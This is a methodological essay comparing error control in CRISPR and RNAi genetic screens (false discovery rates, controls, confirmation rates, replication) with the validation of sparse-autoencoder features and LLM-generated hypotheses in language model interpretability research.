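Semesta, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *A high-throughput CRISPR interference screen for dissecting functional regulators of GPCR/cAMP signaling*, searched for genes that affect how human cells respond to a drug that acts like adrenaline. They engineered the cells to glow green when the response was active, and used a version of CRISPR that silences a gene without cutting it. Their library had five guides for each of about 18,900 genes, plus non-targeting guides, which match nothing in the genome. As in a knockout screen,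 viruses delivered the guides, mostly one per cell. The rest of the screen had four steps:

1. A week later, the researchers added the drug, and a machine sorted the cells by brightness into low, medium and high groups.
2. They sequenced the guides in each group. A guide that is more common among dim cells probably silences a gene that the response needs.
3. They scored each gene by the enrichment of its three strongest guides, and computed a p-value by comparing all five with the non-targeting guides.
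4. They multiplied the score by $-\log_{10} p$ and ranked the genes by the result.

Using several guides per gene protects against bad guides. One guide may fail or silence the wrong gene, but four different guides are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. In a trial run on 2,325 genes, the top gene was ADRB2, which encodes the receptor that the drug acts on. ADRB2 was a positive control, a gene that a working screen has to detect. Its guides were more than 14 times as common in the dim group as in the bright one, and four of the five were enriched more than fourfold.

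### Guides that target nothing

The non-targeting guides are the negative controls. Semesta and colleagues drew sets of them at random, treated each set as if it were a gene, and scored these "quasi-genes" the same way as real genes. A quasi-gene has no target, so any that passes the cut-off is a false hit.

In an invented example, 5 of 10,000 quasi-genes, or 0.05%, pass a cut-off. If real genes pass by chance at the same rate, about 9.5 of 19,000 would pass without having any effect. If 95 genes pass, the estimated false discovery rate (FDR) is 9.5/95, or 10%. Raising the cut-off lowers the FDR and shortens the list of hits.

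Semesta and colleagues set the false discovery rate at 10% and found 96 hits by comparing the three brightness groups in pairs. The rate for the combined list may be higher, because real hits tend to turn up in several comparisons while false ones mostly turn up in one. The same would apply to hits pooled from several feature dictionaries.

Non-targeting guides also can't reproduce every kind of error. They measure the noise from growing, sorting and counting cells, but not the errors that occur when a guide hits the wrong target. *Optimised metrics for CRISPR-KO screens with second-generation gRNA libraries* (Ong, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains a further problem in screens that cut DNA. Cancer cells often carry extra copies of some stretches of DNA. A guide aimed at such a stretch makes many cuts, and the damage slows the cell's growth whatever the gene does, so the gene looks important.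 Non-targeting guides make no cuts, so quasi-genes would not reveal this error.

### Genes with known answers

In *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens*, Hart, Brown and colleagues (2014) assembled two lists of genes, one more or less known to be essential and the other nonessential, to evaluate screens for essential genes, the genes that cells need to grow. Most of these screens used an older method, RNA interference, in which short hairpin RNAs (shRNAs) reduce a gene's activity without removing the gene.

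For the essential list, they searched half of 68 screens of cancer cell lines for genes whose shRNAs consistently disappeared from the growing cells. They kept the 148 genes that were also active at a steady level across many tissues. For the non-essential list, they chose 927 genes that are practically switched off in nearly all the tissues and cell lines they checked, since a cell is unlikely to need a gene it doesn't use.

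They then scored each gene in the other half of the screens by asking which list its measurements resembled more:

$$
\log \mathrm{BF}_g=\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{essential})}{P(x_i\mid \text{non-essential})}
$$

Here $x_i$ is the change in abundance of one of the shRNAs for gene $g$ in one measurement, and a positive score favours "essential". Hart and colleagues learned the two probabilities from half of each gene list and used the other half for testing. At each cut-off in a screen's ranking, they could then measure precision (the share of the listed genes above the cut-off that are essential) and recall (the share of the listed essential genes that are above it). On a combined score like F1, 48 of the 68 screens reached 0.75, and a few did very badly. A researcher with a single screen and no reference lists could not have known whether that screen had worked well or badly.

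Precision measured this way depends on how many non-essential genes the screen includes. One CRISPR library contained about a sixth as many as another, so its screens had fewer chances to produce false positives and seemed more precise. The lists also contain only clear cases, and screens probably do worse on genes that only some cells need.

Repeated screens gave a second estimate of the error rate. As the researchers added screens, they found fewer new essential genes, but false hits kept accumulating at a steady rate. Over 36 screens, the total number of distinct hits grew as expected if there were about 1,025 essential genes and each screen had a 15% false discovery rate. The estimate from the reference lists was 13.8%.

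Hits among genes that the cells had switched off are almost certainly false, so Hart and colleagues also counted these to compare the older shRNA method with CRISPR. Four shRNA screens with 664 hits each had a background error more than ten times that of a CRISPR screen with 660. When the researchers relaxed the CRISPR cut-off to get 1,319 hits, the error was comparable to that of the shRNA screens, though still lower. They call this analysis preliminary because it covers one CRISPR screen and takes its gene activity data from a different study.

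### What a screen misses

A short list of hits with few false positives can still miss most of the true ones. When Hart and colleagues made the CRISPR cut-off strict enough to exclude every listed non-essential gene, the screen found only 47% of the essential ones.

No one has a full list of the genes that a given cell line needs, so Ong and colleagues estimated the miss rate by comparing libraries. They ran three CRISPR libraries on the same colon cancer cells and split the largest in half to make four. The published libraries mostly use different guides for the same genes, so their results are nearly independent. Together the four found 955 genes, of which 718 appeared in at least two. Each library missed between 102 and 163 of those, or 14–23%. With the largest library left whole, the rates were 9–19%, and Ong and colleagues summarise the range as 10–20%. The misses came mainly from guides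 that didn't work well. Adding guides helped up to about six per gene, and beyond that mostly added genes with small effects.

The estimate is probably too low because it doesn't count genes that every library misses. A screen can miss a gene when another gene does the same job, and better guides would not reveal it. For example, cells have several enzymes that switch off the adrenaline receptor. In the trial that Semesta and colleagues ran, silencing one of them had a modest effect, and silencing either of two others had none. Of the 96 hits in their full screen, only ADRB2 was already known to act in this well-studied pathway.

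### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Many searches produce a p-value for each candidate and have no quasi-genes to compare with. In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a way to choose hits from p-values alone at a chosen FDR, called $q$. It has three steps:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $i$ with the threshold $iq/m$.
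3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and declare that candidate and every one above it a hit.

Here are ten invented p-values, with $q$ = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
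| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.047 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.050 | No | No |

The procedure gives five hits. Accepting every test with a p-value below 0.05 would give seven, and the strict Bonferroni rule, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would give one.

The thresholds come from the same reasoning as the quasi-genes. A cut-off at $p$ lets through at most about $mp$ false hits on average, so if $k$ candidates pass, the fraction that are false is at most about $mp/k$. This is 10 × 0.024/5, or 4.8%, for the first five candidates and 6.8% for the first six, which is too high. The third candidate misses its own threshold but is included because the list of five qualifies as a whole.

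The false discovery rate is an average over many experiments, so any one list of hits may contain a larger share of false hits than $q$. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent, or dependent in certain favourable ways.

### Testing a whole dictionary

Searches of a feature dictionary usually start with a ranking too. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a widely cited method that keeps the features that best predict an outcome, then has a language model describe them. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) preselects features much as Kantamneni and colleagues did for their probes, then ranks them by their weights in a small classifier. These rankings don't show how many features would have scored as high by chance.

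With 32,000 features and a p-value cut-off of 0.05, about 1,600 features would pass even if none were related to the outcome. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) works through a case in which 100 of 10,000 features really respond to an experiment. Even if the test finds all 100, about 495 others pass by chance, so about 83% of the hits are false. If the real features all had very small p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate would return about 111 hits, of which about 11 would be false.

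Rare features are the most likely to be missed because of this correction. Suppose an experiment has 200 texts in each group and a feature is active in eight texts, all from the same group. Its p-value is about 0.007, which would be convincing for a single planned test. But if it were the only real feature among 32,000, it would need a p-value of about 0.000003 to pass at a 10% false discovery rate, which is impossible with only eight active texts.

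Carlson controls the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. With $k$ = 10, for example, the researcher can limit the chance of ten or more false discoveries to at most 5%. He does not rely on Benjamini–Hochberg because features overlap in meaning and depend on one another in complicated ways. His method estimates this dependence by resampling the data, so it need not assume the worst case. The guarantee holds for large samples and small $k$, and Carlson designed the method for studies with a few hundred participants and tens of thousands of features. He also avoids preselecting promising features, because doing so could discard real effects and gives researchers another way to influence the result.

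### Decoys for features

Knockoffs are another way to control the FDR. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a variable that has the same correlations with the other variables but is made without using the outcome, so, like a quasi-gene, it can look important only by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews in 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, made a knockoff of each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables. Each feature's statistic is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

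$$
W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,\qquad
\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q
$$

For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j$ below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones lie above $t$, and the procedure picks the smallest $t$ that satisfies the inequality. With $q$ = 0.1, it selected 129 features, so the inequality allows at most 11 features with $W_j$ below $-t$.

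The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar claims in the introduction that the method needs no assumption of normality, but acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract. The knockoffs are also random, and the results come from one seed, so another seed could lead to a different set of features.

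Some of the supporting figures are weak. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences it was trained on. Enkhbayar reports that the statistics of the selected features were 5.4 times as large as those of the rejected ones, but the selection itself guarantees a gap. Taking the top quarter of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution would give a ratio of about 2. The conclusion that 75% of the examined features carry no relevant signal doesn't follow, because a feature with relevant signal can miss the cut-off for lack of data.

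The method can also miss related features, because it tests whether each feature adds information beyond the other 511. If an SAE has split "praise for actors" into two nearly identical features, neither adds much to the other, and the method may select neither. The initial filter excluded over 98% of the dictionary, including most rare features. It didn't use the labels, so it doesn't add false hits, but nobody knows what it missed.

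### Discovery scores and interventions

None of these corrections would have removed the punctuation feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found, because the difference between the human and machine texts was real in that dataset. FDR control limits chance associations, but it doesn't test whether the hits will work for other things people often want to do with them, such as steering the model.

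Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, separate the two goals. Discovery scores, such as correlations, differences in class averages and probe weights, use only activations and outcomes observed on ordinary prompts. The effect of an intervention depends on how the model's output responds when someone changes the activations. For a small change, that effect is approximately

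$$
\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]
$$

Here $H$ is the set of activations for a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to them, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output $F$ is to each activation. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used in training.

One example from Guo and colleagues has two activations, which are always equal, and an output that depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising that activation by one will raise the output by one, but raising it alone does nothing. We can't learn this from the prompts, because the two activations never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove a general version: if an intervention moves the activations in a direction that the observed prompts never vary in,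 scores from those prompts can't determine either the size or the sign of its effect without assumptions about how the model behaves in that direction.

They also split the gap between a probe's prediction and $\alpha$ into three parts. The slope across prompts may differ from the model's local sensitivity. The probe's prediction may include activations that the intervention doesn't change, as in the example, or leave out some that it does. And the size of the change may be correlated with the sensitivity across prompts.

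In experiments on four language models, each with its own SAE, the median effect per unit of steering was 2.8–4.6% of what the probe implied. Among single features whose removal changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored low partly because it read only the last token and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Removing the top-ranked feature for the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results.

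The features in the example came from a method that estimates each feature's importance and then applies Benjamini–Hochberg. In 28 comparisons among features selected this way, the gradient estimate ranked the feature with the strongest steering effect first 16 times, the method's own statistic did so 3 times and the probe weight once. The gradient only approximates the effect of small changes, and when the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half for most features. Guo and colleagues still recommend using discovery scores to find candidates, and direct evidence about an intervention to support claims about its effect.

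### Controls for the follow-up test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes closest to using the full set of controls in a genetic screen. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of two small Pythia models and linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. They tested this rule on four kinds of fake feature per SAE, including a random direction and a scrambled copy, and all 16 failed.

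They then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE, removed each feature's contribution in turn, and checked on new text whether the model got worse specifically at predicting the linked token. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed. Matched controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but linked to other tokens, passed in 0.5% of cases. Enrichment therefore helps identify features with this specific effect, but more than half of the enriched features tested did not show it.

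The follow-up test can also miss real effects, so the researchers ran it on positive controls, which were directions computed from the gradient that should strongly affect the chosen token. On the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these controls, and 40% of the enriched features passed. On the larger model, the controls often had the wrong effect, so the failures there are hard to interpret. Even on the smaller model, a test that detects strong artificial directions may miss the weaker effects of real features. Activating a feature where it is normally inactive gave a higher pass rate, 65%.

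Sixteen fake features is also a small sample. Even if they were independent draws, a rule that accepts about one fake in six could still reject all sixteen. A genetic screen typically has hundreds of non-targeting guides.

### What dictionaries could copy

A simple way to produce many fake features is to shuffle the outcome labels among the texts. Scoring every feature again then shows how many pass the cut-off by luck. In an invented example, if 400 features pass with the real labels and an average of 60 pass with shuffled ones, about 15% of the hits are probably due to luck. Shuffling the labels keeps the correlations between features intact and doesn't require rerunning the language model. Like non-targeting guides, shuffled labels can't reveal a fault in the data.

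A planted concept could serve the same purpose as ADRB2. A researcher might add a remark about the weather to 5% of the texts in one group and check whether a weather feature is among the hits. Repeating this with other concepts, lower rates and subtler wording would give an estimate of recall. This tests the real model and its dictionary, unlike planting directions in synthetic data, but easy concepts would inflate the estimate.

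Researchers could also estimate a miss rate, as Ong and colleagues did. They could search several dictionaries for the same outcome, collect the concepts that turn up in at least two, and report how many of these each search missed. They would first have to match features between dictionaries. Geneticists avoid this step because gene names are the same in every library.

Split features cause the same problem as redundant genes, since removing one may change little while its near-copy is still active. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups of features first and then examining the features in the groups that pass. This could recover concepts that single-feature tests miss, but the result would depend on how the researcher forms the groups.

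A reference set would be even harder to build for sparse autoencoders. Features that reappear in nearly every run, like the stable half of Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, could serve as the positive list, but these are easy to find, so recall measured on them would be too high. There is no obvious way to build the negative list. Hart and colleagues could count hits among switched-off genes as false because a cell can't depend on a gene it doesn't use, but a feature only becomes a candidate by being active.

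## Confirming hits with new data and different methods

A false discovery rate estimates the share of hits that are false but doesn't identify them. To find the real hits, geneticists test them again in tiers. They run a focused second screen on the candidates, then test single genes, and finally use an orthogonal assay, a test that relies on a different technique and so doesn't share the first screen's errors. Each tier costs more per gene than the last, so it covers fewer genes.

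### A second screen with a smaller library

*Genome-scale CRISPR screening for modifiers of cellular LDL uptake* (Emmer, Sherman and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for genes that affect how liver cells take up LDL, the particles that carry "bad" cholesterol in the blood. The researchers knocked out nearly every gene in a line of liver cancer cells, using six guides per gene, then fed the cells fluorescent LDL and collected the brightest and dimmest 7.5% of cells. At a 5% false discovery rate, they found 95 genes whose loss reduced uptake and one whose loss increased it. The screen missed MBTPS2 and MYLIP, two genes already known to affect uptake.

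Emmer and colleagues suspected that other real genes had also missed the cut-off, so they relaxed it. They kept all 554 genes with an estimated false discovery rate below 50% for reduced uptake, and all 170 with a rate below 75% for increased uptake. They built a new library with 15 guides for each of these candidates and 1,000 non-targeting guides. It was a tenth the size of the original, so they could test each guide in more cells.

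At a 5% false discovery rate, 118 of the 554 candidates (21%) and 45 of the 170 (26%) were confirmed on retesting. The confirmed genes included MBTPS2 and MYLIP. Retesting only the 96 original hits would have missed at least 67 of these 163 genes. A loose first cut-off makes sense when a second test will remove most of the false hits it lets through.

The second screen used the same cells and the same measurement as the first, so it could have repeated some of the first one's errors. Emmer and colleagues therefore used the new library to test the hits in other ways. To check whether the genes affected uptake in general, they measured the uptake of transferrin, an iron-carrying protein that cells take in by a similar route. The hits for transferrin overlapped little with those for LDL. They also repeated the LDL screen in cells without the LDL receptor, where they expected most of the hits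 to have no effect. A surprising number, 45 of the 118 and 17 of the 45, had similar effects there.

These screens all rely on the same guides, so a guide that also cuts the wrong gene would do so in every screen, even though the researchers call the screens orthogonal. Human genetics provides better independent evidence because it involves no guides. Twenty of the 163 genes contain a variant strongly associated with LDL cholesterol in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The 163 genes also had stronger associations on average than other genes of the same length.

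### What two imperfect tests can do

A second, independent test can remove most of a screen's false hits. Suppose 200 of 20,000 genes matter, and a screen detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 45% of its hits are then real. If the second test detects 80% of the real hits and passes 5% of the false ones, about 93% of the remaining hits are real.

| Stage | Real genes | Genes with no effect | Share that are real |
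|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |
| After the screen | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| After the second test | 128 | about 10 | 93% |

More than half the hits from the screen are false, although its false-positive rate is only 1%. The second test removes nearly all the false hits, but it also loses 32 real genes, in addition to the 40 that the screen missed.

The confirmation rate, the share of retested hits that hold up, is 138/358, or about 39%. In general it is

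$$
c = \pi w + (1-\pi)\,\alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{c-\alpha}{w-\alpha}
$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of retested hits that are real, $w$ is the share of real hits that the second test detects, and $\alpha$ is the share of false hits that it passes. A confirmation rate of 39% fits a list in which 45% of the hits are real. A rate of 5% would mean that none were real, because the second test passes 5% of false hits.

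The calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors. Suppose that 50 of the 198 false hits come from a fault that both tests share. All 50 pass the second test, along with about 7 of the other 148. The second test then confirms 185 of 358 hits, so the confirmation rate rises to 52%, but only 69% of the confirmed genes are real. A follow-up test that shares faults with the first can therefore confirm more hits because it is worse at removing false ones.

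### Confirmation rates from four screens

Researchers differ in which candidates they retest and how much they change in the second test, so their confirmation rates vary a great deal:

| Screen | Hits retested | Held up | What changed in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL uptake | 554 for reduced uptake | 118 (21%) | More guides per gene |
| LDL uptake | 170 for increased uptake | 45 (26%) | More guides per gene |
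| Protein disposal | 48 | 11 (23%) | Different silencing molecules |
| Protein disposal | Top 10 of the 48 | 8 (80%) | Different silencing molecules |
| Yeast growth | 120 significant | 116 (97%) | One pair at a time |
| Yeast growth | 95 below the cut-off | 59 (62%) | One pair at a time |
| Tau level | 481 | 155 (32%) | More guides per gene, a second cell line |
| Tau level | 43 of the best from the previous row | 5 (12%) | One gene at a time, in human neurons |

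The protein-disposal screen is from Pegoraro, Voss and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of Mammalian Protein Quality Control Factors by High-Throughput Cellular Imaging*. They used siRNAs, short RNA molecules that silence a gene, to look for genes that help cells destroy misfolded proteins. They then retested 48 genes in the same assay with siRNAs of a different chemical design. The 48 included five genes for parts of the proteasome, the cell's machine for breaking down proteins, which were added as controls. Pegoraro and colleagues estimate a false discovery rate of about 20%, which matches the top ten genes, eight of which held up. Only 3 of the other 38 did, so 77% of all 48 failed.

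The yeast screen had a much higher confirmation rate, 97%. In *Multiplex neurodegeneration proteotoxicity platform reveals DNAJB6 promotes non-toxic FUS condensate gelation*, Resnick, Qamar and colleagues (2025) used yeast strains that grow slowly because each makes a protein linked to a neurodegenerative disease. They added genes to the strains to see which restored growth. The first set was 132 chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold. The retest was a similar growth test on one pair of gene and strain at a time, so the 97% is mostly evidence that the effects are repeatable in yeast.

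The researchers also retested candidates that they expected to fail, which few studies do. None of 77 predicted negatives restored growth. But 59 of 95 candidates that had shown some improvement without reaching significance held up, so the significance cut-off missed many real effects. Resnick and colleagues estimate that the screen detected about 66% of real effects, assuming that the 175 confirmed pairs are most of those that exist. But by their counts, about 197 pairs fell into this intermediate group, and they retested only 95. If the rest held up at the same rate, the screen detected only about 49%. The untested pairs may have been less promising, in which case the true figure lies between the two.

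### A hit that reverses in another kind of cell

Tau is a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In *Genome-wide CRISPR screen identifies protein pathways modulating tau protein levels in neurons*, Sanchez, Acker and colleagues (2021) screened 18,360 genes in cells from a nerve-tissue tumour. They found 481 whose loss seemed to lower or raise the amount of tau. In a second round, they used ten guides per gene, three time points and two cell lines, one grown from a single cell of the other. To pass, a gene had to be a strong hit in at least two of the six screens, and 155 genes passed.

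They then picked 43 genes that had been strong hits in at least six of their eight screens in tumour cells and knocked them out one at a time in human neurons grown from stem cells. Only five had the same effect in neurons, 3 of the 20 that had lowered tau and 2 of the 23 that had raised it. Two others, FBXW7 and NCOA6, had lowered tau in the tumour cells but raised it in neurons. Most of the hits that recurred across the tumour-cell screens therefore did not carry over to neurons, the cells the researchers cared about.

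The 12% figure may be too low. A gene passed only if both of its guides shifted tau by at least one standard deviation from the mean. If that mean and standard deviation came from the tested guides themselves, only the more extreme genes could pass, no matter how many had a real effect. Sanchez and colleagues offer other explanations for the low rate, including that they edited the neurons while the cells were still developing.

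The researchers studied one gene, TSC1, further. Mice that lacked it in certain brain neurons had more tau, as expected. But when the researchers reduced its activity in rat neurons, the number of tau clumps did not change significantly. A gene can therefore pass several tests of the original claim that it affects the amount of tau, and still not support the claim about disease that makes people interested in it. The rat test was fairly weak, however, because it reduced the gene's activity by only 39%.

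### Replication by other groups

A laboratory that retests its own hits does so with the same habits, equipment and cells. In 2008, three groups published siRNA screens for human genes that HIV needs to infect cells. A 2009 meta-analysis by Frederic Bushman and colleagues found that only three genes appeared on all three lists, although each group had reported more than 200. The groups had used different cells, measured infection at different times and filtered their results in different ways. The lists agreed better on the kinds of cellular machinery involved than on individual genes.

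The lists can be correct even if they overlap little. Suppose HIV needs 1,000 human genes and each screen finds a random 20% of them, with no false hits. Each list then has 200 correct genes, but any two lists share only about 40, and about eight genes appear on all three. Overlap depends on how much each search misses as well as on how many of its hits are false. The same is true of the overlap between concepts found in two feature dictionaries.

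For years, psychiatrists studied "candidate genes" for depression, chosen because their biology seemed plausible, such as genes involved in the chemical messenger serotonin. Many small studies reported links to depression, and others seemed to replicate them. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidates in several large datasets, the biggest with more than 440,000 people. They found no clear support for any of the 18, and as a group these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

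Part of the trouble was that replication was loosely defined. If researchers can count a different variant of the gene, a different measure of depression or an effect in one subgroup as support, they will often find some. Genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the whole genome for links to a trait, follow stricter rules. A variant usually needs a p-value below 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by roughly a million independent tests. Researchers then test the same variant, or a close neighbour that people nearly always inherit with it, in a new sample of people. They have to measure the same trait, find an effect in the same direction, and use a sample large enough to detect it.

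The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because of the winner's curse. A result that passes a strict cut-off has often done so partly by chance, so its estimated effect is too large. Suppose a variant's true effect is three standard errors and the cut-off is about 5.45. The variant passes in fewer than 1% of studies, and when it does, its estimated effect averages about 5.8 standard errors, nearly twice the true effect.

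A researcher who believes that estimate will plan too small a follow-up. If the effect really were 5.8 standard errors, about a quarter as many people as before would be enough to detect it with 80% probability at the usual 0.05 level. With the true effect, a follow-up of that size succeeds only about 31% of the time, so the researcher would probably conclude that a real variant was a false hit. Similarly, the feature that best predicts an outcome among thousands will usually predict it less well on new texts.

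### Testing the description without the feature

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Rajiv Movva and colleagues bring this kind of follow-up to feature dictionaries. Their method, HypotheSAEs, is the one that Peng and colleagues rely on when they argue that SAEs are good for finding unknown concepts. It looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. It works as follows:

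1. Turn each text into an embedding and run it through an SAE, which gives a list of feature activations per text.
2. Select a small number of features that best predict the outcome, using a regression that sets most weights to zero.
3. For each selected feature, show a language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that don't activate it at all, and ask for a description of the difference.
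4. Give a language model only the description and a set of held-out texts, and have it mark which texts fit.
5. Test whether these marks predict the outcome, with a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The SAE plays no part in the last two steps, so a finding doesn't depend on the feature being accurate. If the description is wrong about the feature but still predicts the outcome on new texts, the researcher has learned something true about the texts. If it doesn't predict the outcome, the test will usually reject it. Carlson's method for controlling false discoveries, described in the last section, doesn't need held-out texts because its SAE learned its features from other texts, without seeing the outcome, and the method tests all the features together.

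This second stage is why, as Peng and colleagues argue, a poor feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. In the invented experiment from the last section, a feature was active in eight of 400 texts, all from the same group of 200. Its p-value of 0.007 was too large to survive correction for 32,000 features. Suppose the feature misses half the texts that contain its concept, but still ranks among the top 20 and gets a good description. A language model then reads 400 new texts of the same kind and finds 16 that fit the description, again all in one group. These include texts the feature would miss. The p-value is now about 0.00002, far below the 0.0025 that a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests requires.

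The fourth step now has to be reliable. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models' labels with the majority vote of three experts, on properties such as metaphor and political charge. The best model had an F1 score of 0.80. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random in their own system, the number of significant hypotheses about news headlines fell from 18 to 12. Random errors like these hide real effects, but errors related to the outcome are more dangerous because they can create false ones. For example, a model might be more likely to label a speech hostile when it recognises the speaker's party.

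Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches from the US Congress, and compared it with a topic model and with methods that ask a language model for hypotheses directly. They reported that it produced about twice as many significant findings as the alternatives. But Sengupta and colleagues, who developed a rival system called ExperiGen, measured how accurately OpenAI's language model GPT-4o could predict outcomes when given each method's hypotheses. On 12 of 16 test sets, GPT-4o was less accurate with the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs than with no hypotheses or examples.

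This comparison is not entirely fair to HypotheSAEs, because five of the ten tasks had fewer than 1,000 examples, which is little data for selecting features. On the congressional speeches, with 40,000 training examples, it did slightly better than the older method, HypoGeniC (73.9% against 72.6%). Prediction accuracy also isn't the same as discovery, because a hypothesis adds nothing to GPT-4o's accuracy if GPT-4o could have guessed it, or if it is true but applies to few texts.

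### A replicable finding with the wrong explanation

On the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker (p < 0.001), and Sengupta and colleagues' system found the same association. But members use the phrase to speed up routine business, which the majority party controls, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the researchers tested sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed.

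Held-out speeches from the same sessions would have confirmed this hypothesis every time, because they have the same imbalance. This is the same problem as the 50 false genes that pass both tests in the invented example. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) may have a similar case in a comparison of chat models. One of its hypotheses is that answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contain more malformed characters than those of a Qwen model. The difference may be real in the collected answers but come from the software that delivered or saved them. Collecting new answers through different software would settle this, but collecting more through the same software would not.

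ExperiGen looks for such problems by having one language model propose hypotheses and another test them, over several rounds. In the speech example, the proposing model identified the session as a possible alternative explanation and requested a test that accounted for it. Sengupta and colleagues report that human reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the hypotheses ExperiGen had accepted, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. If the figure for earlier methods is about right, roughly one in every four or five hypotheses that pass a significance test on held-out data is false or spurious. But that figure comes from the developers of a competing system and depends on what their reviewers considered spurious.

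ExperiGen's follow-up test also misses a lot. The researchers gave it hypotheses from published studies as positive controls. With the system's default language model, it validated 70% of the easy hypotheses and 50% of the hard ones. With a more capable model, it validated 90% and 70%.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, deal with alternative explanations earlier, when selecting features. Their method asks the researcher to name covariates, which are known properties of the texts such as topic or period. It divides the texts into groups by covariate and subtracts each group's average from both the feature activations and the outcome:

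$$
\tilde z_{i,m}=z_{i,m}-\bar z_m^{(g_i)},\qquad \tilde y_i=y_i-\bar y^{(g_i)}
$$

Here $z_{i,m}$ is the activation of feature $m$ on text $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, and the bars mark averages over text $i$'s group, $g_i$. A feature that predicts the outcome only because both are more common in one group loses its advantage. The method also gives rare groups more weight so that large groups don't determine the whole selection.

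Xu and colleagues tested this on collections of bill summaries with planted differences. When the topics of interest were rare, their method's hypotheses matched the planted differences with an F1 of 0.53. The ordinary selection from HypotheSAEs scored 0.23, the same as hypotheses that a language model wrote after seeing random texts. The ordinary method had no information about which topics mattered to the researcher, so it may have found other real differences instead. Subtracting averages doesn't help when an effect goes in opposite directions in different groups, as with the procedural phrase. For such cases, Xu and colleagues add variables that let each feature have a different effect in each group, which raised the F1 from 0.36 to 0.58.

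They also asked experts to rate the helpfulness of hypotheses from congressional speeches and transcripts of maths lessons on a scale of 1 to 5. The two methods agreed on most hypotheses. Those that only the new method found averaged 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary method found. These averages seem to come from five hypotheses per method, each with two raters, which is too few to be confident about a gap of 0.6.

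Adding a covariate can't separate two explanations that always occur together in the data. The speeches Xu and colleagues used date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans had a majority in both chambers, so we can't tell from those speeches alone whether a phrase goes with the party or with the majority. Sengupta and colleagues could separate the two only because they had speeches from an earlier Congress. The method also can't correct for a covariate that the researcher didn't think to include.

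### Intervening on the model

New texts can confirm a claim about texts, but a claim about how a language model works needs a test on the model itself. One such test is to change the model's activations. This can serve as an orthogonal assay because it doesn't rely on the associations that produced the hit. In the Pythia experiments described in the last section, fewer than half the enriched features passed a test of this kind.

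But such an intervention isn't fully independent of the discovery. Researchers usually remove or add the SAE's own direction, so if that direction mixes two concepts, the intervention changes both. Geneticists reduce the same risk by testing a hit with new guides. For a feature, researchers can do the equivalent by changing the model's input and leaving the SAE out of the test. Suppose researchers suspect from an SAE that a model screening job applications favours people who mention volunteering. They could add a sentence about volunteering to some new applications and an equally long sentence about something else to others, then compare the model's ratings.

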